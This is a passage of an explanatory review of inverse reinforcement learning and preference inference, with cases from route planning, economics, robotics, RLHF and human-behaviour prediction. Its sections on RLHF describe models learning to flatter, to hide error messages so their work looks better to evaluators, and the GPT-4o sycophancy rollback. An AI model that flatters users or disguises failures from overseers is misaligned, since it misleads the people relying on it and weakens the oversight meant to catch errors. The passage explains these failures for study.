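"Quality" here means agreement with the routes people took. A recommendation counts as correct only if it matches the user's route exactly, so one different side street makes it a failure. The percentages are relative to an existing baseline, the fastest route with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, but these were tested only in a smaller set of cities because worldwide data weren't available. The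 overlap between recommended and actual routes, a more forgiving measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% for cars.

The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode. Some users presumably took a road because the app told them to, so the agreement may partly reflect Google's own earlier advice.

One of the learned rewards improved predictions without reflecting a preference. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty for private roads and produced the right recommendation. The reward corrects for the map's error and doesn't mean that drivers prefer gated roads. If someone later corrected the map but left the reward in place, the model would overrate the road. The researchers acknowledge that some of the learned rewards don't reflect what users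 want.

They also dealt with some mistakes by removing trips that contained loops or were unusually long, with help from specialists who had years of experience with routing data. A loop might be a wrong turn or a pleasant detour, so excluding it requires a judgement about what drivers want. People made that judgement before the algorithm received the remaining trips.

The study provides an unusually large comparison of error models. In nine test cities, the researchers gave several methods the same detailed reward model:

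| Assumption about drivers | Exact matches, cars |
|---|---|
| They take the best route, with no random choices | 46.8% |
| Noise at each turn | 49.9% |
| Noise over whole routes | 50.1% |
| Noise over the next stretch of road, then the best route | 50.3% |

Allowing for noise helped, but the results of the three ways of doing so are within half a percentage point of one another. The researchers suggest that the last one may do best because people consider many routes nearby and only approximate the rest of the journey. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence about how people plan, even with data from 110 million trips. This uncertainty doesn't matter for an app that only has to suggest a good road, but it does for a machine meant to correct people's planning.

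### Forecasting choices under new conditions

In economics, the standard example of inferring preferences from choices over time is John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine or keep it running. Rust had about ten years of records and assumed that Zurcher was minimising the company's expected costs over time. Rust used the mileage at which Zurcher replaced engines to infer how Zurcher weighed the price of a new engine against the growing cost of keeping an old one.

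The resulting model could forecast how often Zurcher would replace engines if their price changed, but the only test was how well it fitted the existing records. Like the other economists' models described earlier, it explained surprising choices by unseen reasons, never by mistakes.

The opening of the BART rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area tested a forecast of this kind. In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues estimated commuters' preferences from the choices commuters made before BART was available to them. They predicted that about 6% of commuters would use it, and about 6% did. The official forecast was 15%. McFadden's model was simpler than Rust's because it dealt with single choices rather than sequences, but it had to predict the use of an option that wasn't in its data.

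This is good evidence of transfer, but not of separation. Suppose commuters overestimate waiting times for all public transport. A model fitted to their choices would represent them as hating waiting, and it would correctly predict that many of them would also avoid the trains. The forecast would be just as accurate even though the model was wrong about how much they dislike waiting.

The difference matters when economists use inferred preferences to recommend a policy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for anyone to learn the effect of a cut from past changes. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish buyers wanted under the existing tax, then simulated the car market under different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could raise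 more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off.

If Denmark made the change, its tax receipts and emissions would show whether the first two forecasts were right, but no such figures would show whether most citizens were better off. That claim assumes that buyers choose the cars that serve them best within their budgets. If many buyers underestimated their fuel costs, the model could predict sales perfectly and still be wrong about who had gained.

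### A helicopter that outflew its pilot

A machine can sometimes do better than its teacher, even when every demonstration is flawed. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, recorded an expert pilot, Garett Oku, flying aerobatic manoeuvres several times with a remote-controlled helicopter. Their algorithm estimated the path that the pilot intended, and a computer then flew it. (It inferred a path and not a reward function, so this isn't strictly IRL, although the researchers point out the similarity.)

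They treated each flight as a distorted copy of the same ideal path. The model allows for three distortions:

- random errors in position, in the controls and in the sensor readings;
- differences in timing, because the pilot might reach the top of a loop slightly earlier on one flight than on another;
- slow drift, because even an expert finds it hard to keep a flipping helicopter over one spot.

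The algorithm lines up the flights in time before combining them. Otherwise, averaging the positions at each second would mix the top of one loop with the descent of another, and a helicopter might not be able to fly the resulting path.

Repetition helps because the pilot's errors differ from loop to loop. Suppose he flies five loops and, at a given point, his height is off by about 1 metre in a random direction each time. The average of the five will typically be off by $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ metres. But if he flies every loop 1 metre too low, the average will also be 1 metre too low. Christiano's table could supply any number of loops, and averaging them would remove every error except those the pilot makes consistently.

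For some consistent errors, Coates and colleagues relied on advice instead. The pilot knew that the helicopter should stay in place during a flip, so they added this to the data, with some tolerance because a perfectly stationary flip is physically impossible. They also specified that certain loops should lie in a vertical plane. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, another account of the project, calls including prior knowledge a key component of the approach. The algorithm also inferred loops that were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, even without advice that loops should be round.

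The researchers report that the helicopter flew at least as well as the pilot, and often better, and support this with plots and videos of the flights. Their measurements mostly compare the computer with an earlier autopilot. During rolls in place, for example, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres under the earlier system. They also report that the average error in its first complete airshow was 3.29 metres, which fell to 1.75 metres after it learned from its own flights. This error measures how closely the helicopter followed the path the algorithm had inferred, not whether the pilot had that path in mind. The evidence that the pilot did is that experts agree on what a good flip looks like, and the computer's flips came closer to it.

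### Learning from ranked failures

Standard IRL treats demonstrations as nearly optimal, so a machine that learns from poor ones will usually perform poorly too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by using a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Its method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give more total reward to the higher-ranked of any two demonstrations. It assumes that the ranking is noisy and follows the same exponential rule as the commuter's choices between two routes. A second program then learns to maximise the inferred reward.

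The researchers tested T-REX on Atari games and on three simulated robots that had to run as fast as possible without falling. The robot demonstrations came from a program that was learning to run. The researchers saved a series of its attempts as it improved and gave T-REX only the worse ones, in one test just the worst nine. The trained machine often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration it had seen, measured for the robots by distance travelled.

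This is clear evidence that a machine can recover a goal from behaviour that achieves it badly. The ranking supplied the extra information. In the robot experiments, the ranking came from the true reward function, so it gave the machine correct information about the goal, though only about the order of the attempts. A single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations rules out the reward function that is zero everywhere. It also rules out the exact negative of the true reward function, which behaviour alone can't do.

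A ranking of demonstrations doesn't determine what would be better than the best one. If a robot runs 10, 20 and 30 metres and each longer run ranks higher, the goal may be to run as far as possible or to run exactly 30 metres. T-REX succeeded because the network extended the trend in a direction that happened to be right. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the many comparisons the reward has to satisfy, which make it less likely to fit accidental details of a few attempts. For the robots, they also added a standard penalty for straining the joints, which they had not inferred from the demonstrations.

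The method still worked when the ranking contained many errors. It even worked without an explicit ranking, by treating a learner's later attempts as better than earlier ones. That assumption makes sense for someone practising a video game. For someone becoming addicted to one, later behaviour may be further from what they want, and the method would then learn a goal that favours the addiction. Having people rank the attempts, as developers do when they train language models on human comparisons, relies on the assumption that people judge outcomes more reliably than they act.

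### Recognising the goal of a failed attempt

Psychologists have studied how people infer each other's goals. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to watch a figure move through a simple maze and judge which of a few places it was heading for. A Bayesian model that assumed the figure was noisily rational produced judgements much like theirs. The researchers tested the model against human judgements, so the study is evidence about how people infer goals. If people share a bias about what others want, a model that reproduces their judgements will have the same bias.

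People also recognise goals that someone fails to reach. Even 18-month-old infants will help an adult whose plan they have just seen fail. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, tried to give machines this ability with a system called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. (Zhi-Xuan later led the paper, discussed above, that questions whether preferences are the right thing to infer.)

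One error model attributes mistakes to planning rather than to individual actions. In this model, a person searches for a plan until they reach a limit on effort, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. A machine watching the person works out which partial plans they might make under each possible goal, and updates the probability of each goal as they act.

One test is a maze in which coloured gems lie behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one example, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can then never reach the gem. The system still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. In another example, the agent walks past a key it needs and has to turn back. The system's inference changes at about the same moment as people's, while a noisily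 rational model continues to favour the wrong gem. The noisily rational model treats each backward step as a random slip, so it gives the long walk back too little weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge ten such paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The system's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, against 0.51 for the noisily rational model. They also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a path:

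| Task | Possible goals | Plan search | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with advance information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Finding gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary noisily rational model did no better than guessing in two of the tasks because it has to work out the best action in an enormous number of situations and ran out of computing time. The version in the last column was given in advance the situations that would come up, so it could concentrate on those. By this stage of the path, it was right more often than the plan search in all four tasks. With the unlimited computing power of Christiano's problem, much of the new system's advantage would disappear. The gem maze is an exception early on. After a quarter of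 the path, the plan search ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, against 44% for the model with advance information.

Most of the inefficient paths in these tests came from a simulated planner of the same kind that the system assumes. The researchers also tested the system on five people. Given the first three quarters of a path, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in the block task. The samples are small, but the results show that the error model doesn't have to be exact.

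The list of possible goals matters at least as much. Suppose a limited planner who wants the blue gem has a 40% chance of wasting the key as the agent did, while one who wants either of the other two gems has a 5% chance. With equal priors, the probability of the blue gem becomes

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05} = 80\%.$$

If we add a fourth goal, opening that particular door, and assume that anyone with this goal would certainly use the key there, the probability of the blue gem falls to $0.40/1.50 \approx 27\%$ and the new goal has a probability of 67%. The most probable explanation is now that the person succeeded in opening a door, rather than that they failed in a treasure hunt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only short lists of final goals, while the goals people pursue are easily infinite in number.

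### Which successes bear on the easy problem

Sorting the cases by what their tests could detect puts the largest ones furthest from Christiano's question:

| What the test shows | Cases | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Google Maps, bus engines, human judgements of goals | Agreement with what people did or judged |
| Transfer | Taxi routes, to rarely recorded junctions; BART, to a new kind of transport | Agreement with what people did in new conditions |
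| Separation | Helicopter flight, ranked demonstrations, failed plans in the maze | A goal known independently of the demonstrations |

A method that misunderstood people's mistakes could pass any of the tests in the first two rows. The last row shows that a machine can separate goals from mistakes in practice. But in each case, researchers could recognise success only because they already knew the goal or agreed on what a good performance was. They also used some of this knowledge to make the inference possible, in the form of advice about flips, a ranking of attempts or a short list of gems.

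Christiano's table would include the pilot's advice and anyone's ranking of two attempts, but nothing in it would show that the advice should take precedence over how the pilot flew.

His claim about narrow domains therefore holds, but of his two conditions, knowledge of the errors matters more than rational behaviour. The agent that wasted its only key was far from rational, and the early robots could barely run, yet the machines still identified the goals of both because they had a good enough model of the errors, or a ranking that partly replaced one. Rational behaviour without such knowledge would not have been enough, because someone who wanted to open a door and did so perfectly looks the same as someone who wanted a gem and has just lost it.

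## Whether narrow solutions extend to wide domains

Christiano doubts that methods which work for driving across town would also work for designing a city, because many decisions have consequences beyond a simple domain. He thinks IRL in simple domains might still be a building block for solving the whole problem, perhaps even in a fairly simple way, but that no one can take this for granted without some new ideas.

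### From choosing a route to designing a city

Suppose a machine has learned from drivers' routes that they would pay about 20 cents to save a minute. That is nearly all the information it needs to recommend a route, because the trip will be over in half an hour and one more car makes little difference to anyone else.

Suppose a mayor then asks the machine where to build a ring road. The road will affect which streets are noisy, which shops survive and where people can afford to live, perhaps for fifty years. The drivers' routes contain almost no information about how drivers weigh these effects, because a driver who chose a different route would hardly have changed the noise, the shops or the housing.

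The mistakes are different too. A driver who takes a slow road finds out that morning and can try another the next day. A city builds one ring road, and planners in different cities may all make the same mistake, such as underestimating how much new traffic the road will attract. Records of a hundred ring roads might then contain that mistake a hundred times, and someone who fitted a noisily rational model to them would conclude that planners like congestion.

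Results are also harder to judge in wide domains. A passenger knows whether a taxi has reached the right address, but no comparable test shows whether a city is good, and living there will shape its residents' tastes.

The number of options also matters. Suppose the inferred reward is about right for 999 designs in every 1,000 and absurdly high for the other one, which is unlike anything in the data. A machine that compares 10 designs has about a 1% chance of finding one of these overrated designs. A machine that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it because it has the highest score. There are only a few sensible ways to drive across town, so a route planner is much closer to the first case.

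A wider search isn't always harmful. If the errors follow a bell curve, are independent of the designs' real merits and vary as much as those merits do, on average half of the winning design's apparent advantage is real, however many designs the machine compares. So the danger depends on how large the rare errors are, which is hard to find out for designs nobody has built.

### When a learned reward transfers

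Researchers have made precise studies of transfer in small artificial environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a machine that can choose where an expert demonstrates a task. The available environments share a reward function but have different transition probabilities. A robotics laboratory could create such environments by changing the weight or friction of the objects a robot arm has to move. The machine infers a reward function, works out the best policy for it in another environment, and follows that policy. Its error is the regret, measured by the expert's real reward function.

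Each environment provides evidence about only some parts of the reward function. If every road in the drivers' records were equally noisy, for example, any weight on noise would fit their choices. The algorithm therefore starts by cycling through the available environments to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

Leaving aside constants, logarithmic factors and some technical conditions, the regret in a new environment is at most about

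$$\frac{C}{N} + G + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $C$ grows with the number of independent parts of the reward function that the training environments can reveal. The second term, $G$, measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on parts that no training environment reveals. The third, $E$, is the expert's own regret in the training environment where the expert does worst.

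More demonstrations reduce only the first term. If noise never varied in the records, a billion more trips wouldn't change $G$, and the decision about the ring road would still depend on a guess about noise. More trips can't reduce $E$ either, so the machine isn't guaranteed to do better than the expert. In Christiano's problem, $N$ is unlimited and the table covers every environment, so the only term left is $E$, which comes from the person's mistakes.

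Even the term for mistakes relies on the strong assumption that the expert acts as someone with a slightly different reward function would, and that this reward function is the same in every environment. This covers an expert who is slightly wrong about the objective, or whose choices are more random than the machine assumes. For such errors, the bound on $E$ grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as large when the assumed randomness is off by 20% as when it is off by 10%.

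It doesn't cover the runner who chooses to run when committing on Sunday but chooses the sofa when deciding on Monday. No single reward function close to the true one produces both choices.

Villin and colleagues compared their method with others in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, and the researchers recorded its largest regret across 1,000 new environments. In one version, the ten training environments all differed to a similar degree, and in another, some were much more alike than others.

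| Method | Largest regret (× 100), evenly varied training | Largest regret (× 100), unevenly varied training |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing informative environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the demonstrations came from a single environment, inferring the expert's goal transferred slightly worse than copying the expert's actions. Learning a reward function instead of copying a policy has little benefit if all the evidence comes from one kind of environment. The variety of the environments accounted for most of the difference in transfer.

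In another test, the task was to reach one of three goals in a maze. The algorithm often asked for demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the squares it could reach all had the same value. Twenty demonstrations chosen this way worked as well on the training mazes as 100 collected by cycling through those mazes.

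These results are for small environments in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. Varying the environment is easy in a driving simulator, but researchers can't build ten different cities to see how their residents behave.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can't demonstrate how to live in a hundred different cities, but they can say which of two plans they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and a machine trains to get a high reward. Developers have used RLHF to train general-purpose language models, so it is the widest application of a simple error model.

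The usual model takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If $R(x)$ is the reward for output $x$, the probability that someone prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{R(x)}}{e^{R(x)} + e^{R(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x)-R(y))}}.$$

This is noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, applied to a judgement. The two possible actions are saying "$x$ is better" and saying "$y$ is better", and the value of each action is the reward for the output it names. As with the commuter's two routes, if 73% of people prefer $x$, the inferred reward for $x$ is 1 point higher than for $y$.

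Random mistakes do little harm, since they average out over many comparisons. Mistakes that all lean the same way are another matter. Suppose that people judge each output by $R(x) + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is a bias, and are otherwise noisily rational. Their answers then follow

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(R(x)+b(x)) - (R(y)+b(y))\right]}}.$$

With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting reward function is $R + b$, apart from an added constant. For example, an accurate answer might be worth 3 points and a flattering one 2, while flattery makes an answer seem 2 points better than it is. Then 73% of people would choose the flattering answer, and the program would learn that it is better by 1 point. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

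We could subtract $b$ if we knew it, but $b$ is an error model, and somebody has to decide what counts as error. People would make the same comparisons whether the pleasure of a compliment distorts their judgement or is a small part of what they want from a conversation.

### What people are judging when they compare

The model must also specify which quantity people are judging. In games and robotics, people usually compare two short clips of behaviour, and most researchers assume that they prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider the situations in which a clip starts and ends.

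They propose that people compare regret instead. In a world without chance events, the regret of a clip is the value of its starting position, minus the reward collected during the clip and the value of its final position. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model expects people to be evenly split. Now count the regret:

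$$\text{towards: } -5 - (-2 - 3) = 0, \qquad \text{away: } -5 - (-2 - 7) = 4.$$

If people are noisily rational about regret, about 98% of them will prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips from a grid world. The regret model predicted these comparisons better than the usual model, which is based on total reward. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. The researchers also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function whose optimal policies are the right ones. Comparisons based on total reward don't always do this, for instance when people never make mistakes or when each clip is only one step long.

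A machine can mistake a means for an end if it is wrong about which quantity evaluators are comparing. Suppose evaluators compare two months of a housing project and prefer the one that ends with a building permit, because they expect flats to follow. If the machine assumes that they are adding up the rewards within each month, it might assign 8 points to the permit itself. If flats are worth 10 points, a plan with one permit and finished flats scores 18, while a plan that collects five permits and builds nothing scores 40, though the evaluators would give it zero.

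The regret model avoids this mistake, but it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where people have less expertise. Anyone can see that a robot is walking away from its goal, but to judge from one year of a city's life whether it is moving towards a good future, a person would have to know what the best plan would have been. The mayor hoped to get roughly that knowledge from the machine.

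### Mistakes that evaluators share

Evaluators often see only part of what happened. Suppose two programs fail to install some software. One prints the error message and the other suppresses it, so an evaluator who reads only the log will think the second program did better. A machine trained on these evaluations will learn to hide errors, even if every evaluator reasons perfectly from what they see.

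Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this situation in 2024, assuming that people make noisily rational comparisons of what they believe happened. They showed that a machine trained on such comparisons can make its work look better than it is, or spend too much effort making good work visible. Given exact information about what the evaluators could see and how they formed their beliefs, the machine could correct some of these errors. That would again require an accurate model of the people, and some ambiguity could remain.

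In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model was too agreeable. The company later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. But users presumably meant their ratings sincerely, and users also complained about the updated model.

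People noticed that contradiction quickly because flattery is easy to spot across many conversations. If evaluators all overrated the same kind of city plan, decades might pass before anyone complained.

### Learning subgoals instead of final goals

Perhaps a machine can be useful in a wide domain without knowing what people ultimately want. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the machine learns someone's preferences about the distant future so well that it could carry on without that person. If humanity disappeared, it could even rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Over months or years, it might pursue subgoals very different from those the person would have chosen.

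At the narrow end, the machine learns the subgoals the person is pursuing now. It might learn that they want an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or want to fix one fault in a program without introducing others. It can correct mistakes the person would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace their plans with radically different ones.

In a narrow domain, the machine doesn't have to decide how someone should balance their own welfare against other people's, or what they would want in a world unlike anything they have known. Where their preferences are inconsistent, the machine only needs to do at least as well as a human and make the kinds of improvements that people would reliably accept.

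The machine still needs a way to tell which behaviour is a mistake, and the narrow approach relies on the person to recognise it. This works well for a typing error. The machine could also remind the runner on the sofa of their plan, but deciding whether to follow Sunday's opinion or Monday's would go beyond the narrow approach.

Christiano acknowledges that correcting obvious errors won't be enough once machines can make much better long-term plans than people can. He gives three reasons to think that the narrow approach could still achieve a lot.

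- Some subgoals are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of one's AI systems. A machine could pursue these with all its ingenuity and leave people to decide later what to use the resources for.
- A machine that understands someone's short-term aims could help them think more clearly, by removing errors from their deliberation. The results of that deliberation might then provide a better definition of their values.
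- People with capable assistants might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves.

The last of these is the easiest to imagine for a city. One assistant could forecast traffic, another could estimate costs, and a third could summarise thousands of residents' letters. People would still choose the plan, and each assistant's task would be narrow enough to check. But people would also have to combine the results, and many of the consequences for a city depend on how the parts interact. A faithful forecasting assistant might correct planners who all underestimate the traffic that a new road attracts, but no assistant would be assigned to check whether they are right about what makes a neighbourhood worth living in.

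The argument from useful subgoals has a different weakness, because a subgoal can stop being useful. People want dollars for what dollars can buy, and would stop wanting them if they became worthless. One reader asked how a machine would know that such a goal no longer applied. The reply was that by default it wouldn't, and that somebody would have to make sure it kept learning.

The reader also doubted that a machine could judge what resources are worth in a new situation without at least a rough idea of what people ultimately want them for. Someone in the discussion agreed, and suggested that even without a function precise enough to maximise, the machine could know that people generally want to live and prefer happiness to suffering. That seems reasonable, but it means the narrow approach needs a little of what the ambitious one tries to learn. "Staying in control" raises a similar problem,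 since the machine would need a reliable idea of what counts as real control before it could protect that control. Christiano thinks the machine could form that idea without resolving the cases where people's intuitions conflict.

Helping people deliberate also has risks. The same reader imagined someone who wants to make themselves completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. They can't do this at present, and with time they may see why it would have been a bad idea. An assistant that did it for them would remove the inability that protected them.

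Christiano expected effective narrow value learning to make it significantly easier to control even superintelligent systems, though he admitted that the connection was poorly understood. His three arguments make that plausible, but they don't show that learning narrow goals would solve the easy goal inference problem, because they all rely on the person to work out the rest of what they want.

### Asking the person

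A machine that is unsure what someone wants can ask them. Two papers from 2026 show how this can work in robotics and what information a machine needs before it can ask a useful question.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with an example in which someone teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes stays well away from it. Either they don't care about the laptop, or they are too busy with the cup to think about it.

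The researchers represent this by giving each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop, its own level of attention. If $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in a movement $\tau$, the probability of that movement is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about the feature and $\beta_i$ is how reliably they attend to it. Only the product of the two affects behaviour, just as with the commuter. If the product for the laptop is close to zero, the demonstrations can't show which of the two numbers is small.

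The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, using simulations to judge how much variation to expect. A language model helps it exclude features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with the laptop in mind. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this method recovered the intended reward significantly better than asking at random or passively collecting more demonstrations.

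Someone who struggled to demonstrate everything at once may struggle again. A second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot show two movements and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, forgets what it inferred about neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have little or no weight. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected features. In simulation, the results were on average 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten than those of a standard method that didn't correct its starting beliefs. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the tests.

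Twelve people then tried it. Results improved significantly with either the corrected starting beliefs or an explanation of what to look at, and improved more with both. However, the researchers had told the participants what the robot should do, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop, and had told the robot which feature was neglected. The study therefore shows that people can pass on a goal they have been given, but it doesn't test whether questions can reveal a goal that nobody has stated.

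Asking avoids some of the guesswork in interpreting silence. In the laptop example, one sentence from the person could settle what any number of careless demonstrations would leave open. But as with the helicopter pilot's advice, the machine has to assume that what people say is more trustworthy than how they move, which is easy to accept for a laptop on a table. The answers are also interpreted using the Bradley–Terry model, so a bias that people share when they compare movements would enter the reward in the same way as flattery does.

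The method for finding good questions can also miss consistent mistakes, because it assumes that the person has carefully taught any feature that hardly varies across demonstrations. Someone who misjudges distances and always brings the cup too close to the laptop will give very consistent demonstrations, so the robot will not ask about the distance. Habitual mistakes like this matter most in a wide domain, yet they are the least likely to prompt a question.

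The robot also can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list. In the coffee task, the researchers supplied four relevant features and four distractors. No such list exists for planning a ring road, and a machine that had never represented the sound of lorries at night could be completely certain about its plan.

Even with a complete list, the hardest part may be weighing the items against each other. When the simulated person attended only to the neglected feature, the robot learned quickly at first, but its results later got worse in tests with one such feature. The person's answers showed how they felt about that feature but not how much of the others they would give up for it. Some of the twelve participants also had trouble weighing the features. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature the robot had asked about over the others, and another preferred to balance them all themselves.

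## Whether more capable AI makes the problem easier

A more capable machine could draw up its own list of what might matter to people living near a ring road, and it might predict their answers so well that it rarely had to ask. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to make such predictions fairly good, but wasn't sure it would help with the rest of the problem. Large-scale tests of prediction have since provided evidence about his forecast.

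### Predicting what people will choose

The best-known attempt is Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in the training data.

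They scored each model by the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and giving two options equal probability scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
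| Choice among three options, when the most similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models, each of which psychologists had designed for one kind of task. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment.

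Predicting the next choice can be easier than it looks. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds with two slot machines, and the machines swap which one is better after round 50. The person plays machine A until round 55 and machine B from then on. A rule that says "the same as last time" predicts 98 of their last 99 choices correctly. If the rule played the game itself, it would stay with machine A forever.

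Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this kind of task to compare the two abilities. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted to the change less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, in a task that measures how people's exploration changes with the number of rounds left. They reported that its scores and exploration resembled people's. Namazova and colleagues didn't find the human pattern in how Centaur's choices in that task varied with the number of rounds left.

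A complete and correct table would pass both tests, because using it to generate one choice after another would reproduce the person's whole game. Centaur's failures therefore show that some of its predictions were wrong in ways that were not visible in the average score, probably at the few moments when people change their minds.

Another criticism is that Centaur may not be using the instructions that participants received. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat themselves or alternate. The test with the false order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcripts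 also showed participants pressing other keys, and a sensible forecaster would have gone by what they were doing. But even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur beat the specialised models in two of the four tasks. It did best with the original instructions, so it does use them to some extent.

### Predicting one person

Most of these results concern people in general, whereas Christiano's table describes one person. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected choices from 591 people who each did several tasks, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. When the model predicted choices involving risk or delay from behaviour in a quite different kind of task, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.80 for Centaur (lower is better). An ordinary language model given the same evidence but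 no special training scored 0.74, so the training added little there. The improvement depended on seeing the same person's behaviour, which suggests that some habits carry over between tasks.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted the missing answers correctly about 50% of the time across 29 subject areas, compared with 39–42% for leading general-purpose models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that training on human behaviour improved predictions of how answers are distributed across a population by 46–63%, but predictions of individuals by only 4–12%.

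Some researchers build "digital twins", language models that use detailed information about a person to answer questions in their place. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) finds that the twins' answers correlate only modestly with those of the people they copy, about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence. So Christiano's forecast has come true for groups of people in familiar experiments, but is still some way from coming true for individuals.

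If later models closed the gap completely, researchers would have the table that the easy problem starts with, and a machine that followed it could only imitate the person. Chiron also estimates 109 psychological characteristics, such as anxiety and conscientiousness. These describe a person more compactly than a table does, but a high anxiety score doesn't show whether someone who cancels a holiday has made a mistake.

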